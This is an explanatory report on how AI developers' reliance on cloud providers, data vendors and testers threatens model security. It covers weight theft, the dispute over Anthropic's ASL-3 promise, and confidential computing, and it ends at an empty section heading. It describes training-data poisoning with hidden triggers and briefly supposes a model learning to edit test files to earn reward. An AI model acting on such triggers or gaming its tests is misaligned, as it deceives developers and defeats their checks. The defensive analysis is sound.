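# AI developers' dependence on outside cloud, contractor and data suppliers as a safety and security risk

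## What AI developers buy from outside suppliers, and what is at stake

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on outside suppliers for computing, data, labor and testing. This is common in industry, where a specialist can often do a job more cheaply than its customer could. In AI it raises questions of safety and security, because a supplier may have the finished model on its machines, influence what the model learns, or find out what the developer plans next.

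In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the industry as a network in which one organization is upstream of another if its inputs "materially enable" the other's AI work. They used automated searches to find links among about 9,700 organizations in more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network is densest around the 36 model makers where the search started, and it leaves out private deals.

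### One model from data to release

The model a developer makes is physically a file of numbers. A large language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next word. The model weights are the numbers in that series that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. For example, a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. A thief would still need expensive chips to run the copy, but would pay nothing for the original training and could retrain the copy until it no longer refused harmful requests.

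Developers copy much of their training text from the public web and buy other material from data vendors, companies that sell training data, human ratings or training environments. Cen and colleagues give Scale AI and Mercor as examples. Much of what vendors sell is skilled labor, such as a chemist writing worked answers or a lawyer reading two drafts and marking the better one.

In the first and longest stage of training, the model guesses the next word throughout an enormous body of text, and after each batch of guesses an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the guesses better. This takes thousands of chips working together, and the power and cooling to run them. Many developers rent all of that from a cloud provider, a company that runs its own data centers and rents out computing in them. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center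 is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's Claude was running on one million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, at sites in three American states. Anthropic used most of the chips to answer users' requests, and used a portion of them for training runs in the evening, pausing those runs during the day.

Developers need people for the next stages. The model learns to imitate worked answers written by people, and people's ratings teach a second, smaller model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, so that its predictions can serve as a score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by trial and reward. An RL environment is a simulated task for this training, scored automatically or against a rubric. An RL environment for programming might contain a software project with a bug, a command line and a set of tests. The score is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they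 fail. The model attempts the task many times, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Let τ be one attempt at a task, R(τ) its score, and π_θ the model with weights θ. Training looks for the θ that maximizes the average score, E[R(τ)], over attempts that π_θ produces. The developer's wishes enter this process only through the tasks and R, and when a developer buys a ready-made environment, a vendor has written both. Anyone who tampers with the environment can therefore change what the model learns. A stolen environment is also useful to a rival, because it provides a working exercise for a skill that the developer thought worth paying for.

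Developers also guard their training methods, including the mix of data, the order of the stages, the settings of the algorithm and the design of the scores. A rival that learned these methods could skip the failed experiments behind them. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, which gives some idea of what a rival might save. Much of the activity on a developer's rented machines may therefore be unpublished work. An intruder who altered the methods instead of copying them could spoil a costly training run or change its result without anyone noticing.

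Developers also buy some of their pre-release testing, and outside testers often see a model months before the public does. Irregular, a security company, sells AI laboratories services that include red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) disclose that three of them work for Irregular and that some of their recommendations, including better standards for red-teaming, could enlarge its market.

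After a model is released, its weights must be loaded into the memory of every group of chips that answers users, so the number of copies grows with the number of customers. Cloud providers also sell access to Claude through their customers' existing accounts, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

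### Control, theft, leaks and visibility

Control over training is the developer's power to decide what its model learns, and when. Suppose a vendor delivers a thousand programming tasks in which a model can pass the tests by editing the test file. The model earns full marks for doing this and learns to edit tests. The vendor may have meant no harm and simply written the tasks in a hurry.

An attacker could do something similar on purpose, by poisoning training data to plant a behavior that stays dormant through normal testing and appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, or trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year program that studied these triggers, run by IARPA, the research agency of the United States intelligence community. In its example, an attacker poisons the training data of a system that detects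 network intrusions, then adds the trigger to his own traffic so that the system misses it. The report concludes that no single organization can practically vet all the public datasets and third-party models it takes in, and that nobody yet knows how to remove a trigger completely without damaging the model. The conclusion about vetting concerns public and third-party material in general. Data that a developer commissions comes in smaller batches, which the developer can sample and check, but a person reading samples may still miss a trigger that testing did not reveal.

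Security against theft means that nobody copies the weights, code or data without permission. For example, a technician at a rented data center who has administrator rights on a server could copy the weights to a drive. Whether a defense covers him depends on its threat model, a statement of which attackers the defense is meant to stop and which it is not. A lock on the server room stops a burglar but not someone with a key. Calling a model "secure" is therefore not very informative unless the developer specifies the attackers, who could include criminals, the developer's own staff, its suppliers' staff and foreign intelligence services. Gekker and colleagues argue that states pose threats that no AI company can handle alone.

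A developer's secrets can leak even if no one takes its model weights. A developer that orders five thousand tax law exercises reveals what its next model will be good at to the vendor and anyone who reads the vendor's messages. The breach at Mercor raised this kind of concern for the developers that bought from it. Cloud providers learn about developers through ordinary business, without a breach. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its computing suppliers may "gain insight" into its operations and computing needs, and that this could inform the strategies of companies that also compete with it.

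Visibility is how much of a supplier's work the developer can see. If a vendor promises ratings by physicians and delivers a spreadsheet of scores, the developer can't tell from the spreadsheet whether physicians, students or a chatbot produced them. Reese and colleagues note that organizations that acquire finished models often have little or no view of the data and process behind them. A developer that buys finished data is in much the same position, one step earlier in the supply chain. Poor visibility does no damage by itself, but it allows damage from a bad dataset or a careless technician to continue for longer before anyone at the developer finds out.

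### Who depends on whom in late 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, described the company's dependence on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". A November 10 amendment listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

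OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are less certain. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, compiles company statements and press reports as of December 4, 2026. It puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $730 billion, three quarters of it with Oracle and Microsoft, but cautions that many of the amounts are upper limits. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures are from its prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times. An empty cell means only that these sources give no amount.

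| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | | about 300 |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 250 |
| Amazon | about 110 | 138 |
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | about 161 | |
| Google | about 121 | |
| SpaceX's AI unit | up to 120.5 | |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | |
| Lambda | about 41 | |
| CoreWeave | | up to 22.4 |
| Cerebras | | more than 20 |

Both developers are adding suppliers. In November 2026 OpenAI took 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Both are also moving from renting computing by the hour toward leasing whole sites. OpenAI's largest such lease may be a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Under Anthropic's version, called Anthropic Direct, Forlini writes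 that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, so Anthropic would depend less on its competitors and more on landlords and contractors.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX own large data centers and train their own models. SpaceX also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic while its AI unit develops the rival model Grok. Companies that own their data centers don't have to worry that a technician at an outside data center will copy their weights, but their own technicians still could, and they may still buy data and testing from outside suppliers. They also still depend on chip factories. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its reliance on chip making in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, as a significant vulnerability. TSMC also manufactures the main AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, so most entries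 in the table depend on the same factories.

AI developers pay their suppliers, and some of those suppliers also invest in them. The Tech Portal, in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), reported that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement, and that Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Business Standard, in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), reported that Anthropic conceded in an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing. A supplier with $100 billion in a customer's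 shares has a strong reason not to ruin that customer, but the team inside the same supplier that builds a competing model would gain from whatever it could learn about the customer.

Even Anthropic's supplier relationships are only partly public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investment newsletter *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Both sides named only four of the eighteen relationships. Akamai disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Data vendors are even harder to match to customers, because these filings mostly cover computing and developers have good reason to keep quiet about what they are training their models to do and who supplies the data. Scale AI and Mercor are important vendors, but a table of their customers and contract values, like the one above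 for computing, would be guesswork.

### Why several suppliers help and hurt

A developer that fears losing a supplier will want more than one, but each added supplier raises the chance that at least one will fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has k suppliers, each of which fails in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all fail is p^k, which shrinks as suppliers are added.

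Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of stopping delivery and a 5% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the other suppliers. If a developer uses three suppliers instead of one, the chance that all deliveries stop falls from 5% to 0.0125%, a factor of 400. But if all three suppliers hold the same secret, the chance that at least one leaks it nearly triples, from 5% to 14.3%.

Using several suppliers also protects a developer's supply less than it seems to. If only one of three suppliers is still operating, it may have far too few chips to carry the whole load, and partial interruptions become more frequent with more suppliers. However, a developer can limit leaks by giving each supplier only part of the secret. This is easier with data orders than with model weights, because any group of machines that runs the whole model needs all the weights.

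The step from p to p^k assumes that suppliers are independent, but suppliers that share software are not. Cloud companies and data vendors use many of the same operating systems and free software libraries. If an attacker puts malicious code in an update to a shared library, every supplier that installs the update is exposed in the same week. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its target through software or a service the target relies on.

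Suppose that in 1% of years a shared component fails and makes all three suppliers fail, and that in other years each fails independently with a probability of about 4.04%, which keeps every supplier's total risk at 5%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³, or about 1.01%. That is roughly 80 times what it would be if all failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared component. The chance of at least one failure falls only from 14.3% to 12.5%, so the developer's secrets still face most of the added risk of using several suppliers, even though the developer has lost most of the protection it was paying for against all three failing at once.

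Counting suppliers by name can hide a common point of failure. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties in AI supply chains, observes that the big infrastructure companies often also sell related services such as data processing and monitoring, so two contracts may depend on one firm. A developer can also create a common point of failure itself. Anthropic built a software layer that distributes its work across different chips and clouds, which Forlini describes as a way to lower costs and rely less on any one supplier. A serious flaw in that layer could affect all of those clouds at once.

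## Model weights on other companies' machines: the dispute over Anthropic's security promise

Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and other companies, so copies of its weights are on those companies' machines. In 2025 Anthropic promised to protect the weights against a list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams. That November, Anthropic staff and an outside critic argued publicly about whether the promise covered espionage by the companies that own the machines.

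### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed it, the company had to protect the model's weights under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. On May 22, Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed it.

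The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered terrorists, politically motivated hackers, criminal hackers from small groups to organized syndicates, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state actors that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's maker.

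In a footnote, Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees. It would defend against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It would not promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request it for a limited time, or insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced.

Most of that exclusion was new in version 2.2. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision". The company explained its reasons in the changelog of a later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For CBRN weapons, it worried that many people could use a model without safeguards, and it thought a trick that gets around the model's refusals was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. For models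 able to automate AI research, it worried that the model could sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the day after the activation. He pointed out that criminals commonly break into companies by taking over employees' accounts. If many technical staff can reach systems that process weights, a defense that doesn't try to stop those employees may also fail against criminals using their accounts. He also suspected that Anthropic had relaxed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one, though he acknowledged that it might have complied throughout, for example with temporary measures too burdensome to keep up.

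Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 56 hours to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. These controls help against an attacker who comes in through an employee's account or over the network, but a technician who reads the weights directly from a server's hardware doesn't need anyone's approval or the monitored connection.

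### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, published his criticism in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. He had sent Anthropic a version of it one to two months earlier. His argument was roughly this:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at companies that host its weights.
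2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, for example by altering entry logs or by redirecting a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
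5. Anthropic was therefore not highly protected against a group on its own list, and was probably in violation of its policy.

Habryka's evidence that these were ordinary data centers was indirect. He pointed to the many regions where Amazon's and Google's customers can use Claude, which suggests where the machines are but not how they are guarded. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or entry logs it could be sure nobody had altered. To show that physical access would be enough, he cited the long history of attacks on hardware and a paper in which Anthropic described the measures needed to protect a model from someone with access to the machine. He said most of those measures were not yet standard in data centers.

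Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He put the chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high, because a company that got caught would lose more than it could gain and its executives could go to prison. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is below 10%. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). At a 10% chance of getting caught, it would pay off only if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value.

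That calculation leaves out what the executives would personally risk. Amazon and Google would also risk devaluing their large holdings of Anthropic shares, so on these numbers a theft would not be worth the risk for either company. But Habryka's case against Anthropic doesn't depend on how tempting the theft is, because Anthropic had promised protection against certain types of attacker, whether or not they were likely to try.

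### The replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked whether the weights would be safe even if executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon backed an attempt to take them. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 14 amendment had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

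Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the same amendment put the attack out of scope, and that this was a separate point from Clinton's. The two replies are compatible, since Anthropic can apply the same controls everywhere without claiming that they stop every attacker. But Clinton's first reply doesn't answer Habryka's question of whether the controls would stop the owner of the machines.

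Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. For models at this level, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

Another participant defended the cloud companies' engineering. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software under its cloud servers, so that its own staff cannot read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated hardware protections. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while in use, is meant to reduce this problem.

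### Insider, vendor or outside attacker

The amendment answers Habryka only if a cloud provider's staff and executives count as insiders. Version 2.2 treats people differently depending on how one classifies them:

| If the cloud provider's employee is | Then under version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| an insider with access to systems that process weights | Anthropic does not promise to stop him |
| an insider without that access | Anthropic promises protection |
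| a vendor's employee | Anthropic must document how the standard is met at the vendor, with no separate rule on the vendor's own staff |
| part of a corporate espionage team | Anthropic promises protection |

Karnofsky based his reading on the ordinary security meaning of "insider". He cited a page by CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency, that counts anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources as an insider. This can include contractors and vendors. The footnote also sorts insiders by their access and never mentions their employer.

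The rest of the text supports Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and defines sophisticated insiders, but not who counts as an insider. Anthropic's stated reason for the amendment was that a relatively small number of employees could steal a model, which does not justify excluding the staff of three of the world's largest companies. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100.

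Karnofsky disputed the larger figure because he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and didn't know why the footnote used the other wording. He said he considered partners' employees with physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights to be in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he had not followed all the details of how it vetted its partners.

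This brought the two much closer on what the promise meant. If a technician who can open the server is in scope, Anthropic has to be able to stop him, and the main question is whether it can. In its 2025 report Anthropic listed the controls that partners must have:

- multi-factor authentication and role-based access
- code review by more than one person
- integrity checks and logical separation of systems
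- protections against insider threats
- audit logs, penetration testing and approval for access to deployed models

These controls would make theft harder for a single dishonest employee, but they are less reassuring if an executive gives the order, because the provider runs them and could weaken them. The physical attacks the same report describes are office break-ins and coercion of employees, and it gives no detail on protecting servers from people who work in the data center. Habryka did not show that anyone could extract the weights from the machines Anthropic uses. His reading of the promise is more convincing, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic broke it.

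The exclusion for about ten non-state actors with state-level resources might have given Anthropic a better defense. Habryka rejected it, partly because an insider at a data center wouldn't need to exploit an unknown software flaw. But the exclusion depends on an actor's capabilities, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon may well be able to find such flaws. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on the exclusion in the discussion. It would also be hard to extend to smaller cloud companies such as Lambda and Nscale, from which Anthropic has since agreed to rent computing.

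Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the company met the standard and then shared their decision with the board. No outside body was responsible for settling the dispute. If the two had found that Anthropic didn't meet the standard, it would have had to adopt temporary measures giving the same assurance or, if none were possible, delete the weights.

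### RAND's security levels

Version 2.2 also told Anthropic's security staff to align, where appropriate, with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. The amounts are rough guides to what an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort |
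|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

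Anthropic's ASL numbers come from a separate scale that it introduced in 2023 and modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. ASL-3 covers many of the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but SL3 includes insiders, and Anthropic excludes those with the most useful access. An espionage team inside a cloud provider is hard to place on RAND's scale because it might have the staff and budget of an SL3 attacker but would start with physical access that an outside group could spend millions trying to get.

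### What Anthropic has promised since February 2026

During the argument, Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point, and he doubted that so much specific detail had been a good idea. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, no longer lists the attackers in scope or requires models in a partner's environment to meet the same criteria, and it does not define "insider". Anthropic says that lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" for future models, and that it now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

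Anthropic's policy still gives some protection to weights held by partners. The company promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which in 2025 included the controls it required of partners, and to publish changes in regular risk reports. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But Anthropic no longer names corporate espionage teams as attackers it promises to stop, so a critic could no longer make Habryka's argument in the same form.

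Version 3.4 uses RAND's scale in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks security roughly at SL4 would probably be necessary for models that can replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. It does not claim to have reached SL4, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects to find defenses against the best-resourced attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that work on two of these projects had begun by April 2026.

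Under the recommendations, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This would include cloud providers that build rival models. If Google and Anthropic were both under such a regime, Anthropic could meet the recommendation even if it couldn't stop Google from copying Claude. Until such a regime exists, Google would count as a potential thief if it were among the strongest plausible attackers.

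### The record of stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights as of December 2025. In a 2026 incident at Anthropic's data vendors, a few contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, but nobody took its weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic stopped the contractors from using the model by closing their access, which would not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights.

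Weights have leaked from companies that received them legitimately. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models. The model was far less valuable than a current Claude, but the leaker worked for a company Mistral had trusted with the weights, and Habryka and Karnofsky were arguing about the status of such people.

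The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence against theft by cloud providers than against theft by outside hackers. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may learn of a theft only from access records, unusual network traffic or the appearance of the model elsewhere. A cloud provider controls many of those records, and if it studied the weights privately to improve its own model, the copy might never appear in public.

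## Encrypting model weights against the cloud provider

A developer can encrypt its weights before uploading them to a cloud provider, so that anyone who copies the file can't read it without the key. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, so on an ordinary server they are unencrypted in memory whenever the model is answering users. The provider's administrators may be able to read them there, and so may an intruder who takes over the operating system or someone with the right equipment and physical access to the machine.

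Cryptographers have methods for computing on data without decrypting it, but these are far too slow for large models. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, cites one such system that generates about 0.2 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the machine decrypts the weights only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. On current cloud servers, an enclave is often a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with other customers' virtual machines. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.

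### How the weights reach protected memory

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes a design for running finished models this way. In its threat model, the attacker completely controls everything outside the enclave, including the server, the network and the storage, and the developer, the user and the cloud provider are all potential attackers on one another. The threat model therefore covers a dishonest provider, whereas Anthropic's staff and its critics disagreed about whether the company's 2025 security promise did.

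The developer first encrypts the weights with a secret key K and puts the result in ordinary cloud storage. It must then trust its own staff and every machine that still holds an unencrypted copy. It must also trust the encryption for a long time, because a thief could keep the encrypted file until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. If the developer trained the model on the same provider's machines without protection, those machines have already held the unencrypted weights in memory. The design doesn't cover training, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of the most dangerous models could also train inside an enclave, or destroy the unencrypted copies afterward.

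Next, the provider starts an enclave containing a program that can load and run models. The hardware computes a fingerprint m of the software, which changes if anyone alters the software. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one (pk) and a private one (sk) that never leaves the enclave. The hardware then signs the fingerprint and the public key together:

attestation = Sign(m, pk)

The signing key traces back to the chip maker, so the developer has to trust that company. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, the developer has to trust that the chip has no back door, that AMD keeps its root keys secret, that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its certificate service is genuine. The developer also has to trust the maker of the AI chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes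 Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. *C8s* (2026), a newer design, checks the attestations of the processor and the Nvidia chip together, which makes it harder to pair a protected processor with an unprotected AI chip.

A valid attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the developer had approved the program's fingerprint, it would pass even with a bug that leaks weights or a hidden function that copies them. The developer therefore has to trust whoever wrote and built the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both the developer and the provider be able to read the source code, build the program separately and compare the results. The comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same file. The build tools also need protection, because a supply-chain attack on them could put malicious code in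 the one place where the weights are readable.

A key service then checks the signature and compares m with a list of approved programs. If both are in order, it encrypts K with pk and sends it back. Only the enclave has sk, so the message can safely cross the provider's network. However, the protection depends heavily on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | Benefit | Whom the developer has to trust |
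|---|---|---|
| The developer's account at the same cloud provider | Easiest to set up | The provider, which could bypass the rules and use the key, and everyone who can change those rules |
| A machine the developer controls | The provider can't change the rules | The developer's own engineers, who must build the service securely and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | The same engineers, and the chip maker for the safety of the key itself |

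The most convenient place to keep the key doesn't protect the weights from the provider. Keeping the key inside the enclave is the strictest option, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's security report as effectively requiring it for SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop leading state attackers. This option is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

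Finally, the enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. Nvidia's H100 can receive them in encrypted form and keep them in memory that the rest of the server can't read. If a chip lacks this feature, the weights travel to it from the processor unencrypted, an approach Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". Large models also need several chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. According to slides from the software company Nutanix, the H100 and H200 don't protect the fast links between chips, but Nvidia's newer B200 does.

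Throughout this process, the developer also has to trust whoever physically holds the machine. In a cloud, the company that hosts the hardware usually also runs the software that manages the virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that AMD's threat model treats this software as untrusted but assumes the company will not attack the hardware.

### Availability in 2026

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design is a reference for builders, and its publication doesn't show that Anthropic runs Claude this way. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI developer Cohere sells a service that runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses an Intel service to check the attestations. When the processor is also Intel's, Intel both makes the chip and confirms that it is genuine. *OpenPcc* reports that Google, Anthropic and Apple have their own designs, but finds that Google's assurances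 are hard for outsiders to verify.

Support also varies by chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs didn't yet offer confidential computing as of an October 2025 industry workshop. Anthropic has since committed to large leases of Google-designed chips, so this gap could matter more to it than any flaw in Nvidia's system. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. That is one writer's estimate, and the main purpose of such services would be to keep users' conversations private, with encrypted weights as an added benefit.

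### How much it slows a model down

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with protection on and off, on one server with an Intel processor and eight B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also published the bad results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests a single H100 rented from Google. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla.

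| Chips | Model and setup | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), tuned software | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, short answers | about 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
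| 8 B200 | Training two in-house models of 41 and about 43 billion weights | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | about 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | about 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the table's figures because they divide the difference in speed by the protected speed. The table uses the unprotected speed as the divisor, as Asad and Grunseid do. Users of the protected H100 also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first piece of an answer. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for similar setups.

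The encryption itself causes little of the worst slowdowns. In another of Asad and Grunseid's tests, with Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, the server sent the chip about 185 commands for each step of generating text. Protection added a little over 12 microseconds to each command. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5, so output fell by a third. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. With patched software, a 72-billion-weight model on one chip typically lost about 1% of its output.

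Chips that work together must encrypt the data they exchange, and bundling can't remove this overhead. It explains most of the loss in training, where chips exchange a great deal of data. A 10% to 13% loss on the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be roughly $600 million to $770 million. This only indicates the scale, because nobody has published comparable measurements for the mix of chips that Anthropic uses, and the $5.93 billion covers more than training.

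The largest models may also be harder to protect than these tests suggest. A two-terabyte model needs at least eleven B200s just to hold its weights, since each has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, but the server that Asad and Grunseid tested has eight. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle under confidential computing. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would let this model fit on one server.

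### Attacks by people with access to the machine

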